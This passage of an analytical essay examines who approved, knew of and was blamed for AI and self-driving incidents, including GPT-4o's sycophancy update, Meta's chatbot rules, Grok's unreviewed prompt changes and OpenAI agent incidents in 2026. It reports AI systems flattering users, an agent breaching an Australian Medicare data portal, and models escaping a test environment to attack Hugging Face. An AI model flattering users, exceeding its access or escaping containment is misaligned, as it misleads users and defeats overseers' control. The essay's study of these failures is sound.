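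The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had described the problem. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a chat channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal assessments. The difference matters when assigning blame, because ignoring a specific warning is worse than ignoring vague unease.

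OpenAI took the blame as a company and named nobody. Altman had announced the update as an improvement. After OpenAI withdrew it, Joanne Jang, who headed Model Behavior, the team that had doubted the update, helped explain it to the public. She told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

OpenAI then changed its approval rule, promising to approve each new model's behaviour explicitly and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and users liked the model. OpenAI had found a harm that no existing sign-off covered and added a sign-off for it, which the drift hypothesis does not predict.

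OpenAI did not say who would give the new approval. That August, it moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training. Jang left the team to start another project, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. If the team is responsible for the approval, it now reports to the leader of a group whose work it has to judge.

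In October, soon after the new rule was introduced, Turley told staff that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A tester who wanted to block a popular version under the rule that autumn would have been working against that goal.

### Meta's approved rules and xAI's skipped review

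In August 2025 Reuters published details of internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman said they were mistakes.

It is unclear how so many approvers let this through. The document was more than 200 pages long, so each group may have read only the parts nearest its own work and trusted the others to check the rest. If so, a smaller group of approvers might have read more carefully. Or they may have read the passages and accepted them, in which case the company would need different approvers or different instructions for them. Meta did not publicly blame anyone who had signed. This counts against the drift hypothesis's claim about blame, although Meta may have disciplined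 someone privately.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It did not name the person. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

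In February Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, had blamed another unapproved prompt change on a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Both times, xAI blamed whoever made the change. That is reasonable if the reviewers never saw the change, but it is also convenient, because it means no manager approved the result. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update that xAI acknowledged as its own, so unauthorised changes were not the company's only problem.

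### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders still know little about who at OpenAI had approved the work these agents were doing.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident raises the most serious question about disclosure, because responsibility depends on when OpenAI's own staff found out. If they knew in June, somebody decided not to tell the Australian government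 or failed to make a decision, much as at Cruise. If they learned of it only in September, monitoring failed, and a different team would be responsible.

The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. A release approval would not have prevented this, because nobody was releasing anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team came only weeks later. The timing doesn't show that the attack caused the reorganisation, which the company reportedly described as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. If the attack had shifted responsibility toward an approver, a body such as the Safety Advisory Group would probably have gained work, but by OpenAI's account the work went to research leaders.

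### Approvals that failed and approvals nobody needed

| Case | Who could approve | Who knew | Who spoke to outsiders | Who took the blame | Who held the mandate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Managers of the self-driving unit | Seven executives and lawyers whom Miller had warned | The unit's representatives, to investigators | The test driver in court, and Uber in the NTSB's findings | A new safety department |
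| Cruise, 2023 | The chief executive, for media statements | More than 100 employees by the next day | Senior leaders and legal, government affairs and engineering staff | The chief executive and other senior leaders | A new chief safety officer |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Not named; the head of ChatGPT oversaw the update | The Model Behavior team | Altman and the head of Model Behavior | OpenAI, with nobody named | Unclear; Model Behavior joined Post Training |
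| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist | Unclear; the approvers had the text | A spokesman | Nobody by name | Unclear |
| Grok, May 2025 | Reviewers of prompt changes | Whoever made the change | xAI, in a company statement | An unnamed person | Reviewers, with a new monitoring team |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI | Research leaders under the head of safety |

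Meta's rules are the clearest example of sign-off that was in place but failed. Cruise's chief executive also had sign-off, but it covered what the company told the press, and the statement he helped draft was incomplete before anyone outside the company saw it. At xAI, the review might have worked if the employee had not bypassed it.

In the Uber and GPT-4o cases, managers decided to go ahead, but nobody had to approve the specific risk that caused the problem. Uber did not need a specialist's agreement to remove the second operator, and OpenAI did not require approval of a model's personality. A new sign-off could plausibly have helped in both cases if the signer had time to test the product and enough standing to refuse. It would have helped less at Meta, where four kinds of staff had already signed off.

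These cases cannot show how often approvals work, because Reuters would have had no story if a lawyer at Meta had removed the passages about children.

### Who investigated and who took the blame

Blame also depended on who was investigating. The court could convict Vasquez but not Uber, which was not on trial. The executives who left Cruise did so while several regulators were pursuing the company. OpenAI and xAI mostly investigated themselves, and neither publicly named an approver who was at fault. The drift hypothesis may look weaker for OpenAI and xAI only because companies prefer not to say who signed off.

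The NTSB is the most trustworthy of the investigators on how an organisation failed. It is independent of the company, and it criticised Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety regulator in the same document. But its rules bar it from assigning blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It must still state a probable cause, and its statement began with the operator. News readers could easily mistake that for a finding of blame, especially since NHPR called her failure to watch the road the "main cause". The NTSB's findings show how it thought Uber had contributed, and they deal largely with the company's safety practices.

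Quinn Emanuel had a different task and different clients, General Motors and Cruise. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and documents, which few outside investigators get, but the firm did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Some contractors who had been at the scene refused to talk after Cruise laid them off. The firm also did not assess whether the cars were safe. Its criticism of the leadership could do little harm to General Motors and Cruise, because Vogt and the nine other executives had already left. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the SEC were investigating, so a finding of deliberate deception would have done the companies much more harm.

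Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's staff had intentionally misled regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission is a reason to give less weight to a hired firm's judgement of its client's motives, but it does not make the firm's timeline unreliable, because the timeline rests largely on messages written at the time. Press summaries add further errors. The software engineer Dan Luu compared five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report with the report itself, and suspected that the journalists who wrote four of them had not read it.

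A company's own account of an incident can explain the process very well. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering review of a service failure. Engineers can describe a missing test without accusing anyone, and other companies can learn from the description. But this style also leaves unclear who was responsible, because "we decided" could mean Altman, Turley or a committee. OpenAI also said it had restored a version with "more balanced responses". But Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had both been too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version.

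Reporters can correct some of these omissions, but their sources have interests too. Some of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries had OpenAI's permission, and others asked to remain anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. Testers who doubted HH before its launch may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were.
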